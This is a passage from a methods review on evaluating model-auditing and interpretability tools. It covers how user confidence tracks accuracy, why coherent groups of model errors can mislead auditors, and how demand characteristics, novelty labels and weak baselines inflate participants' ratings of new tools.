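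Some participants explained the oddities away. One saw that age 38 had the strongest influence on income, wasn't sure why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with SHAP, wrote "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. The test used the same altered data, so it was very unlikely to disagree. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding. These two participants seem to have done something similar. Two others instead made little use of the tool because it didn't explain its numbers.

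Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some machine-learning experience, using charts from the same tools and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This did not significantly change people's confidence that they understood the charts or that the explanations were reasonable, but it lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable. If the researchers had asked only one question about confidence, they could have found an effect or no effect, depending on the wording.

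At most 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score axis represented on any type of chart, and about half showed no understanding at all. Even so, only about a third rated the model's readiness for deployment as neutral or worse.

Still, respondents' confidence in their understanding of the charts had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions about them. By the formula used earlier for satisfaction, the more confident of two random respondents would be the more accurate about 66% of the time. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the tools. People using InterpretML were both more confident and more accurate than people using SHAP, so pooling the two groups would produce some correlation even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy among users of the same tool. The questions were also fairly basic, such as naming the third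 most important feature, which someone can do without knowing what the scores mean or noticing that the data is wrong.

More experienced respondents read the charts better but were slightly less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable (correlations with experience of −0.17 and −0.27). *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports that experts are generally more confident in their own judgements than non-experts. These results are compatible because an expert may be very confident in the judgement that a model is bad.

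### Confidence in individual answers

Average confidence can stay the same when accuracy changes a lot. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested a chat interface that answers questions about a model. They compared it with a point-and-click dashboard with similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine-learning training, and 13 machine-learning professionals. With each tool, they answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes-prediction model, and could choose "could not determine". During the task, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they had answered correctly.

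| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The professionals made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel. With the dashboard, they got 18 of 48 answers wrong, as calculated from the percentages. Yet Slack and colleagues report that this group was about equally confident in its answers with both tools. A study that collected only confidence ratings would have missed one of the largest accuracy differences in this literature.

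The dashboard may have made mistakes hard to notice. Of the professionals' errors, 44.4% were on questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. Answering these meant opening the right tab, selecting the right patient and ranking the features. Someone who didn't select the right patient would probably still have seen a plausible list of features, with no sign that it was the wrong one. The professionals may also have doubted the chat answers too much, since one of them wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves. Similar averages can't show how much each of these contributed.

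At the end of the survey, nine of the 13 professionals agreed that they had been more confident in their answers with TalkToModel, which doesn't quite match their ratings during the task. A direct comparison may detect a small difference that separate ratings miss, or it may partly reflect which tool felt easier. Eleven of the 13 said TalkToModel felt easier. The METR developers who misjudged their own speed had to make a similar comparison from memory.

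Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, found a similarly weak link between confidence and correctness in a simpler task. They studied models that produce an image or a line chart from five numerical settings, called dials in the study. In some models each dial had a plain meaning, such as size or rotation, while in others a dial changed several things at once. Participants saw an output and judged whether one hidden dial was at low, medium or high, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For each model, they also rated the statement "I'm confident I'm right" from 1 to 5. The table covers the two groups of 15 people who had sets of example outputs to help them.

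| Output | Dials | Confidence, out of 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Mixed meanings | 3.99 | 61% |
| Simple shapes | Partly separate meanings | 4.12 | 76% |
| Simple shapes | Plain meanings | 3.95 | 75% |
| Line charts | Mixed meanings | 3.87 | 81% |
| Line charts | Partly separate meanings | 3.75 | 67% |
| Line charts | Plain meanings | 3.89 | 65% |

Average confidence barely differed between groups, while average accuracy ranged from 61% to 81%. The most accurate group was slightly less confident than the least accurate one. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they had some opportunity to adjust their confidence. The accuracy differences are uncertain, though. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and set a very strict threshold to allow for this, and none of the differences in this task met it. Group averages also can't show whether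 the more confident people within a group were more accurate.

The 81% is also a reason to be cautious about accuracy, because that model's examples at each setting looked so alike that people could match pictures without understanding the dials. In a smaller think-aloud study, one participant described relying on "blind trust" in "visual matching". Participants can therefore be confident and correct about an answer while understanding very little about the model.

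Self-reports followed performance much more closely in a second task, where people moved the dials until the output matched a target. For the simple shapes, participants solved 15% of the puzzles and rated the difficulty 6.9 out of 7 when the dials had mixed meanings, compared with 75% and 4.2 when the dials had plain ones. A match percentage was on screen throughout, so participants could see how well they were doing. The gap in performance was also much larger, so it was easier to notice.

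### Feeling that one understands the model

People often overestimate how well they understand things they have never had to explain. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who turn to chatbots for advice, summarises the classic work on this by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Their participants thought they knew how things like zippers and bicycles worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

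According to the same paper, Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion about AI. After seeing explanations of a system's decisions, people felt they understood it but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. This test is particularly relevant to auditors, who want to know where a model will fail next.

A convincing but wrong explanation can raise people's confidence more than their understanding. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), on systems that answer questions about pictures, distinguishes explanations that seem plausible to users from explanations that are faithful to the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives people a false idea of the model and a reason to feel sure of it. Researchers can detect a gap between confidence and understanding only if they measure both. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of perceived understanding,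 suggests overconfidence as one possible explanation for its results, but perceptions alone can't confirm or rule that out.

*PatchLens* (November 2026) compares people's self-ratings with their test scores in more detail. The tool lets people see how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer, then change the prediction by dragging part of the model's processing of one prompt onto another. The participants were non-experts learning how language models produce text, not auditors, so the study is only indirect evidence about audits.

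Of the 61 participants, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions covering nine learning objectives and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they could explain each objective.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
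| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 (57%) | 8.66 (67%) | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | +0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |

PatchLens users got fewer answers right but rated themselves slightly higher. The intervals for both differences include zero, so the data are reasonably consistent with no true difference in either measure. The study therefore isn't clear evidence of overconfidence, because it doesn't settle whether either group knew more or thought it knew more.

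It is even harder to say whether either group was overconfident in absolute terms. To plot ratings next to test scores, the researchers converted a rating of 1 to 0% and a rating of 5 to 100%. On that scale, PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 points above their accuracy and Transformer Explainer users 10.5 points below theirs. The researchers say this conversion was only for display. A rating of 1 could reasonably stand for 25% instead, because someone who understands nothing should still guess a quarter of four-option questions correctly. PatchLens users would then be about 14 points overconfident and Transformer Explainer users almost perfectly calibrated.

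The test may also have made PatchLens users look more overconfident than they were. One question depended on the term "weights" (the numbers a model learns in training), which the PatchLens lessons didn't use. A participant who understood the idea but didn't know the word would have rated themselves highly and got the question wrong. Without that question, the gap in correct answers falls from 1.22 to 0.91.

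Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The correlation between average self-rating and total score was 0.44 for PatchLens (interval 0.06 to 0.75) and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer (0.21 to 0.74). It is unclear whether individuals could tell which topics they understood. Fifteen people gave all nine objectives the same rating, so their ratings can't be used to test this. Among the others, higher ratings went with slightly better answers for PatchLens and slightly worse ones for Transformer Explainer, but both results could easily be due to chance.

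Cronbach's alpha for the nine ratings was 0.95, partly because some people gave the same answer to every question. An alpha this high is normally a good sign, but uniform answers are unhelpful if the aim is to find out what people are unsure about.

PatchLens scored 59.1 on the SUS, well below the usual average of 68, and 35% of its users mentioned difficulty operating the interface, compared with 10% for Transformer Explainer. One PatchLens user said they had spent a lot of time on the dragging feature and didn't think they had got it to work. Evidently, people can find a tool awkward and still feel they learned something from it. PatchLens users also experimented more. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, though this didn't lead to clearly better test results.

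Confidence can also fall for good reasons. Before designing PatchLens, the researchers had 13 philosophy graduate students try one of its techniques in a programming notebook. The students who had been most confident at the start became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. The researchers think this was a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, but people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move except down. Either way, a study that treated the drop as a failure of the tool could have reached the wrong conclusion.

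### Using confidence to decide what to recheck

Confidence ratings are useful for choosing which findings to recheck when time is limited. Suppose the team in the worked example could recheck only 40 of the 100 findings from each tool. Rechecking the 40 with the lowest confidence would catch 20 of the baseline's 34 wrong findings and 16 of the new tool's 34. Choosing 40 at random would catch about 14, so even inflated ratings help a little.

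But 18 of the new tool's wrong findings had a confidence of 90%, and a team that rechecked only doubtful findings would miss them. The team should also recheck a random sample of the confident findings, plus any finding that could cause serious harm if wrong. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that people who feel an issue is already clear are less likely to look for outside verification. If auditors behave the same way, nobody is likely to check their confident mistakes unless the procedure requires it.

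Confidence ratings can be easier to check if the question asks for a prediction, such as "If we ran the model on 20 new pictures like these, how many would it get wrong?" The team can then compare the answer with the number the model gets wrong on new pictures. "How confident are you in this finding?" is harder to check because it doesn't specify what would count as being right. As with the SUS, participants should answer before any discussion.

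Tool designers can also learn from cases where confidence and accuracy don't match. If several people are confidently wrong about the same chart, the chart is probably misleading. If they are right but unsure, the tool may need to show more of the evidence behind its output. Researchers can see these patterns only if they keep the confidence rating for each answer with a record of whether it was correct.

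Confidence ratings can't reveal failures that nobody found. To estimate how many failures participants miss, researchers have to plant known problems, as Kaur and colleagues did, or compare each participant's findings with a list compiled from many audits of the same model.

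## Does a coherent group of examples reveal a real model failure?

Tools that group a model's errors are designed to show auditors similar failures together. The auditor looks through each group, works out what its members share and writes that down as a behavioural hypothesis. An auditor who sees many similar failures at once will probably feel sure of having found a pattern.

Coherence is how much a group of examples appears to share one concept a person can name. For example, 20 photos of stop signs in snow form a coherent group, while 20 stop sign photos picked at random probably don't. Researchers can measure coherence by asking people to rate how well the examples belong together or how easy the group is to describe. They can also ask someone to describe the group, then count the examples that fit the description. Or they can ask several people to describe the group separately and check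 whether their descriptions mean the same thing.

These measures can give conflicting results. If all 20 photos show a snowy street with parked cars, one person may write "snow" and another "parked cars". Each description fits every photo, but a developer would collect different data depending on which one they read. None of the measures requires anyone to look at a photo outside the group, which is a serious limitation.

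### What selection does to a group of errors

The tool picked the photos partly because the model got them wrong, so a coherent group made up mostly of errors isn't good evidence that the model is bad at whatever the photos have in common. People often draw that conclusion, which would be reasonable if the group were a random sample of photos with the shared feature, such as snow scenes.

Suppose a model looks for stop signs in 2,000 photos, 200 of which show snow.

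| Photos | Sign found | Sign missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stop signs | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| All snow scenes | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| The 20 snow scenes on screen | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The model performs exactly as well in snow as it does overall, but it still missed 60 signs in snow, which is enough for a tool that groups similar-looking errors. The user sees 20 snow scenes, 18 of them errors. The group is easy to describe, all 20 photos fit the description, and any two people would probably describe it the same way. The company might then delay its launch in snowy regions to fix a nonexistent problem with snow.

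A significance test on those 20 photos would be even more misleading. A random sample of 20 snow scenes would contain about six errors, and fewer than one such sample in 20 million would contain 18 or more. Someone who did this calculation would correctly rule out chance and might then conclude that snow causes the errors, when the high count comes from how the tool chose the photos. The same tool could probably fill similar screens with night scenes or with signs next to trees, since it has 600 errors to choose from.

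A description can also be too broad. AdaVision participants found that Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Someone who saw 20 such images might well write "stop signs in snow", which also covers clearly visible signs that the detector may detect correctly.

To check a hypothesis, researchers can calculate the performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on the examples that match the description

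For the snow scenes, the gap is 70% − 70% = 0. Someone who used only the 20 photos on screen would get a gap of 60 percentage points.

### Fifteen students and 60 groups of photos

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Nari Johnson and colleagues tested whether people form correct hypotheses from such groups. They trained a model to recognise everyday objects and chose five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, then clustered the photos of each object by how similar they were and how the model did on them, and output the clusters that ranked highest on a measure of error. The baseline was a random selection of the model's errors.

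Each of these three sources supplied four groups per object, for a total of 60. Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing the source of any group. For each group, they looked at 20 photos with the errors outlined in red, wrote one hypothesis describing where the model fails, selected the photos that fit it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three students saw each group, which produced 180 hypotheses.

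To test each hypothesis, the researchers searched for photos that fit its description using CLIP, software that scores how well a picture matches text. They then checked the photos by hand, without knowing which tool was involved or how the model had performed, and kept up to 40. They found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and dropped the other 44. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the performance gap was more than 20 percentage points.

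CLIP tends to return clear, easy views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. In the main analysis, the researchers therefore compared each hypothesis with photos from a similar search for the object's name. The last two rows of the table show two other methods they tried.

| Measure | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
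|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that fit the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct hypotheses, main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct, with a different search for matching photos | 48% | 67% | 89% |

In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Students rated the groups from both tools as easier to describe than random errors, with no significant difference between the tools. Researchers who measured only coherence would have found the two tools about equally good and missed that about half of the testable hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

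The three sources stayed in the same order whichever method the researchers used, but the percentages varied a lot. The claim that Domino beat random errors is therefore much safer than the claim that 73% of its hypotheses were correct. The researchers also had to drop about 17 hypotheses for each tool but only about nine for the baseline, and nobody knows how many of the dropped hypotheses were correct.

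### Did coherent groups lead to correct hypotheses?

For groups from the two tools, the number of photos that fit a student's description was almost uncorrelated with the size of the performance gap (0.08) and with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photos fit, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all testable hypotheses from these tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a tool designed to return high-error groups may return photos that are not representative of the concept they share.

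The correlation of 0.06 is good evidence against a strong link between coherence and correctness, but a modest link remains possible. With about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.15 to 0.27. The verdicts are also uncertain, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 15 photos has a margin of error of about 23 points. Some hypotheses therefore probably ended up on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold, which would push the correlation towards zero.

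The analysis also left out the random errors, which were less coherent and less likely to lead to correct hypotheses. Coherence may therefore help researchers tell a useful tool from a random set of errors, but it doesn't seem to help a user decide which of the tool's groups to trust.

Students often disagreed about what a group showed. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from the two tools, including one described as "broccoli on pizza", and gave three different descriptions for 30%. The rule for equivalence was lenient, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

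Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked for a single concept. In a pilot study without that restriction, people often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. Two students who noticed the same two concepts could therefore have written different descriptions and both been right. The paper doesn't report whether hypotheses were correct more often when all three students agreed, which matters to anyone who uses agreement as a check.

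### Testing descriptions on new photos

One student said it would have helped to retrieve other photos while writing a description, to see how good it was. AdaVision lets users do this. Gao and colleagues compared descriptions written by AdaVision's users with captions that software wrote for Domino's groups, taking five from each method for each of six categories (bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles). They then collected up to 50 new photos that matched each description and counted how often two image classifiers failed on them.

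| Source of the description | Failure rate, larger classifier | Failure rate, smaller classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Just the object, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino rows cover only coherent captions, because Gao and colleagues had already removed those that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or didn't mention the object. The removed captions made up 61.6% of those from the first method and 33.3% of those from the second. Many of the remaining captions described ordinary photos. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but the larger classifier failed on only 10% of new photos that matched it.

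The larger classifier failed over five times as often on photos that matched Domino's captions as on plain photos of the objects, so Gao and colleagues are a bit harsh in describing Domino's failure rates for it as close to the baselines. But the gap is only six or seven percentage points, compared with 27 for AdaVision, so on average only AdaVision's descriptions would pass the 20-point threshold from the student study. Even so, the larger classifier was right about most of the photos that matched AdaVision's descriptions.

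The comparison somewhat favors AdaVision. Domino had only ImageNet's 50 test photos per category to sort into five groups, and the larger classifier got just five or six of those photos wrong on average. AdaVision's users could search billions of photos, and the new test photos came from the same collection. One of the researchers also produced the AdaVision descriptions for two of the six categories. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a coherent caption can describe an ordinary group than they are that AdaVision is three times as good as Domino.

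Domino may have done so much better with the students because they wrote their own descriptions after looking at the photos and studied a model that made many more errors.

### The same problem in text

Researchers who study topic models had to separate coherence from accuracy much earlier. A topic model is software that finds themes in a collection of documents and represents each as a list of words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) measured coherence with a test that has a right answer. People saw five words from a topic and one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. Shown dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people would quickly pick "apple".

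Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model and gave each question to eight people. The kind that was generally best at predicting the words in new documents did worst on the intruder test. In one topic about politics, seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic. Without that word, the list would have looked more coherent but been a less accurate account of what the model had learned.

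Different measures of coherence can also rank models differently. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021), an older model scored higher on ratings, while a newer one scored higher on the intruder test and clearly higher on a popular automatic measure. The researchers also reviewed 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics, and none had used human evaluation.

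One topic in their study looked incoherent but reflected a real pattern. It contained words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "market", and only 23% of people found the intruder. The words come from a newspaper's property listings, which is obvious only to someone who knows that the newspaper prints such listings. An auditor who doesn't know the data well could dismiss a real failure for the same reason.

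More recently, researchers have studied whether readable descriptions of a language model's internal features are accurate. They use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to certain texts. They usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts are a selected sample, much like the 20 snow scenes.

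Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to 56 features and took it themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% for the texts with the strongest activation, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Someone who reads only the strongest examples will therefore tend to think a feature is more coherent than it is.

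In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did the nearest equivalent to collecting new snow scenes. They had a language model write new texts like the ones that activate a feature, then checked whether these activated it too. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were activated by at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those by at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blinded check, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

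Only about 6% of the highly interpretable features had this problem, so coherence was a fairly good guide here. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened texts. The problem may be more common among the excluded features.

A description can also be accurate without identifying a particular feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". McCann also cites work in which features from a language model with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of features from a trained model. Those scores came from automated tests, but they suggest researchers can find describable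 groups even where a model has learned nothing.

Feature descriptions can do well in proper tests. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a feature's description and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and tried to pick that one. With the best set of descriptions, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing. But even an accurate description of what activates a feature doesn't show what the feature does. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature can predict a text's sentiment without affecting how the model judges sentiment, and that the two claims need different tests.

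### Why developers still need coherent groups

If nobody can describe a group of errors, a developer can retrain the model on those examples but can't warn users about the problem or decide where not to deploy the model. They also can't calculate a performance gap, because they don't know which new examples belong in the group. A vague description causes the same difficulty. Two people testing the hypothesis that a model misses stop signs "far away from the camera" may count different photos and get different answers.

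Gao and colleagues retrained the larger classifier on 600 photos, 20 for each of the 30 AdaVision descriptions. Its accuracy on other photos that matched those descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Retraining on 600 generic photos of the same objects raised accuracy on the matching photos to only 82.5%, so nearly half of the improvement came from using the descriptions to choose the photos.

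Some newer tools search for coherence directly, such as the algorithm in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which looks for groups that are both coherent and full of errors. Such groups are worth investigating, but the 20 snow scenes would also meet both conditions.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple researchers, describes a tool that examines a model's correct detections as well as its errors. The tool starts with a hypothesis such as "bicycle at night" and scores how well each object fits it, whether or not the model detected that object correctly. It keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit gets closer. On the paper's own benchmark of expert-defined failures, an average of 73% of the tool's top ten results were right, compared with 63% for the best alternative. One weakness is that the main test uses the steepest trend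 in any stretch of the data. If there are many stretches, one of them may look steep by chance.

Users can run a simpler check themselves by collecting 40 new photos that fit the description, choosing them before anyone knows how the model did on them, and counting the errors. The measured accuracy could easily be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to distinguish a model with 70% accuracy in snow from one with the 10% accuracy suggested by the screen, but confirming a gap of ten points would take several hundred photos.

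## Why do participants rate a researcher's tool favourably?

In a typical tool study, the participant sits with someone who helped build the tool, learns from them how it works, and then tells them how useful it was. People who misjudge their own speed or accuracy may rate a tool too high or too low. But several features of this set-up tend to raise ratings even when participants answer honestly, and some raise only the new tool's rating.

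### Wanting to please the researcher

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. Many participants want the study to succeed, so they tend to give answers that would help it. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this tendency in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India.

In each session, one of two interviewers played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, in random order, and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. She mentioned that one phone used "my new player". The participants, all male, were rickshaw drivers and students at an elite science institute. One interviewer was local, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers. Fifty people took part in each condition.

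| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred her player | Preferred the other | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | | 103 | 41 | 56 |

People who had a preference chose the interviewer's player 2.5 times as often as the other one. Among drivers talking to the foreign interviewer, the ratio was five to one.

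Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly blurry and jerky. When the interviewer claimed neither player as their own, only four of 50 drivers and one of 50 students preferred the bad video. When the foreign interviewer claimed the player showing it, 27 drivers and ten students preferred it. When the local interviewer claimed that player, 18 drivers did. The foreign interviewer's result with the drivers, 27 for the bad video and 19 for the good one, could be a chance departure from an even split, but she couldn't have concluded from it that the good video was better.

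Many participants seemed to believe what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's video for its "better frame rate". *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, a paper on how demand characteristics shape subjective experience, points out that participants form beliefs from cues in a study's procedure and that these beliefs can alter its results. A detailed, thoughtful comment is therefore not good evidence that the accompanying rating is unbiased.

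The students are the better guide to tool studies, because their education and status were close to the interviewers'. They preferred the player the interviewer had claimed by 49 to 25. At that rate, about 11 of 16 such people would choose a researcher's auditing tool over an equally good one. But 38 of 50 students still chose the good video when the interviewer had claimed the bad one, so a large and obvious difference in quality would probably outweigh this bias. Two auditing tools usually differ less obviously than a sharp video and a blurry one.

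Other research has found much smaller effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, responses shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point for ratings with a standard deviation of one point. The effect varied so much that a new study could be expected to find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), telling some of the 2,254 online participants the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their responses.

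However, those online participants never met the researcher and had no reason to care whether a particular piece of software was any good. A moderated tool study is more like Dell and colleagues' interviews, so some upward bias seems likely, but its size can't be estimated from these experiments.

### Calling something new

Dell and colleagues' script used the phrase "my new player", which combined ownership with novelty. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) tested novelty alone. Forty-eight people compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in their "old" or "new" label and in details such as colour.

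Up to 77% of people preferred the version labelled "new". The label had a smaller effect on ratings, changing them by up to 7.1% for the search engines. The label also influenced people comfortable with technology, who make up most of the participants in tool studies.

Describing a tool as AI can have a similar effect. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles. There was no AI, and the puzzles didn't adapt. In an experiment, 100 people did one round with the sham AI and one without. They thought they had performed better with it, but their error rates didn't differ significantly.

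These expectations can also affect measured performance. Ma and colleagues' participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) found that people typed better and reported a better experience when they believed a keyboard was based on research. A participant who expects an auditing tool to work may search harder with it, which could slightly inflate the number of failures found.

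Researchers can avoid labelling a tool as new by calling the tools A and B in the tutorial, consent form and interface. In an hour-long session, they can't do much about participants' enjoyment of something that really is new to them, such as an unfamiliar chart. Reducing that effect requires a longer study, because interest in new technology often peaks early and then declines.

### Effort and agreement

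Participants may also rate a tool higher because they worked hard to learn it and don't like to think the effort was wasted. Psychologists call this effort justification. If participants spend 15 minutes learning the new tool and two minutes on a familiar baseline, this could favour the new tool. A long tutorial could also irritate them and lower their ratings. None of the experiments above tested how training time affects ratings, so giving both tools the same amount of training is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unknown.

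Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, raises ratings when all the statements are favourable. Better-worded items can avoid it. Lewis and Sauro found no sign of it in either version of the System Usability Scale (SUS), so it probably affects ratings less than the developer's presence in the room does.

### The comparison and the people in it

Almost any tool looks good next to a bad enough baseline. Researchers have an incentive to choose a weak baseline, or at least little incentive to spend months improving it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of text entry studies* (2025) found signs of publication bias in research on typing methods, and linked this to a culture of publishing only when a new method is faster than some baseline. In such a culture, a weak baseline makes a paper easier to publish. The best remedy is to compare the tool with what people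 already use, set up by someone who wants that alternative to do well.

A comparison can be unfair even when the judges don't know which tool produced each design. In *AI Prototyper* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people design app screens, ten practitioners rated anonymised designs on a nine-point scale. Designs made with the tool averaged 7.64 for meeting requirements, against 4.77 for those made by hand. But the judges rated every design whether or not it was finished, and some of the handmade ones may have been partial drafts. The gap may therefore partly reflect how much people completed in the time, which is a real advantage of the tool but doesn't show that it led to better design.

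Order effects can favour either tool, since practice helps the second one and tiredness hurts it. Counterbalancing removes the average effect if using either tool first helps people about equally with the other. That may not hold when people learn from only one of the tools where models tend to fail.

Recruiting colleagues makes politeness more likely, because they will keep seeing the researcher after the study. Colleagues may also have heard about the tool or share the assumptions behind its design. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), on a system that helps people write prompts, took two precautions with its four participants, who were all from the researchers' own institution. The person running each session had no authority over the participant, and participants marked the output against a printed checklist before discussing it. Both precautions take little effort and are worth copying,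 though their effect could not be tested with only four people. Recruiting strangers is better when enough qualified ones are available.

Dropout raises ratings when people who dislike a tool leave before the questionnaire. Suppose 20 people start a two-week trial, and five who would have rated the tool 2 out of 5 stop using it. If the other 15 give it an average of 4, the published average is 4.0 instead of 3.5. The bias is probably small in a one-hour session, since few people walk out, and in the bank study the dropouts left during the baseline round. For longer trials, researchers should report how many people started and send one question to those who left, asking why.

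### Rating new features without a comparison

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports usefulness ratings from a study with no baseline. The tool, AdaTest++, extends AdaTest, in which a language model suggests test sentences and the user marks whether the model under audit handles them correctly. AdaTest++ lets users request tests in plain language, offers fill-in-the-blank prompt templates based on experts' strategies, shows all topics in a tree, and adds a "Not sure" label.

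Six practitioners from a large technology company each audited a commercial model for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. Three looked for identity-based bias in a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot. In the exit survey, they rated most of the new features very useful and the templates somewhat lower.

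The high ratings are weak evidence that the features helped, because nobody audited a model without them. Participants also knew they were testing new features, and since most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, some participants may have been rating the work of colleagues. The lower rating for the templates is more informative. Politeness should raise every feature's rating by roughly the same amount, so a feature rated lower than the others probably has a problem.

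Yet the templates directly produced about 37% of the failures found in both audits. In the sentiment audit, participants averaged 10.1 failures from templates, 11.6 from AdaTest's older method of generating similar tests, and 5.6 from tests they wrote themselves. A feature can evidently be awkward but productive. However, we can't tell from these counts how many failures people would have found without the templates, since they would have spent that time on something else.

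The participants found 0.83 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier studies of the original AdaTest. Those studies gave people a specific topic and some starting tests, so their task was easier. The similar rate could mean that the new features helped a lot or not at all.

The recordings of participants thinking aloud are much more informative than the ratings. They show that people had hunches they couldn't turn into a prompt, which explains the template problem. One participant looking for religious bias said "There is a goldmine in here somewhere" but didn't know how to phrase the request. Participants also used the templates more in the second half of the session, which suggests that they were still learning and that a rating after 30 minutes may have been premature.

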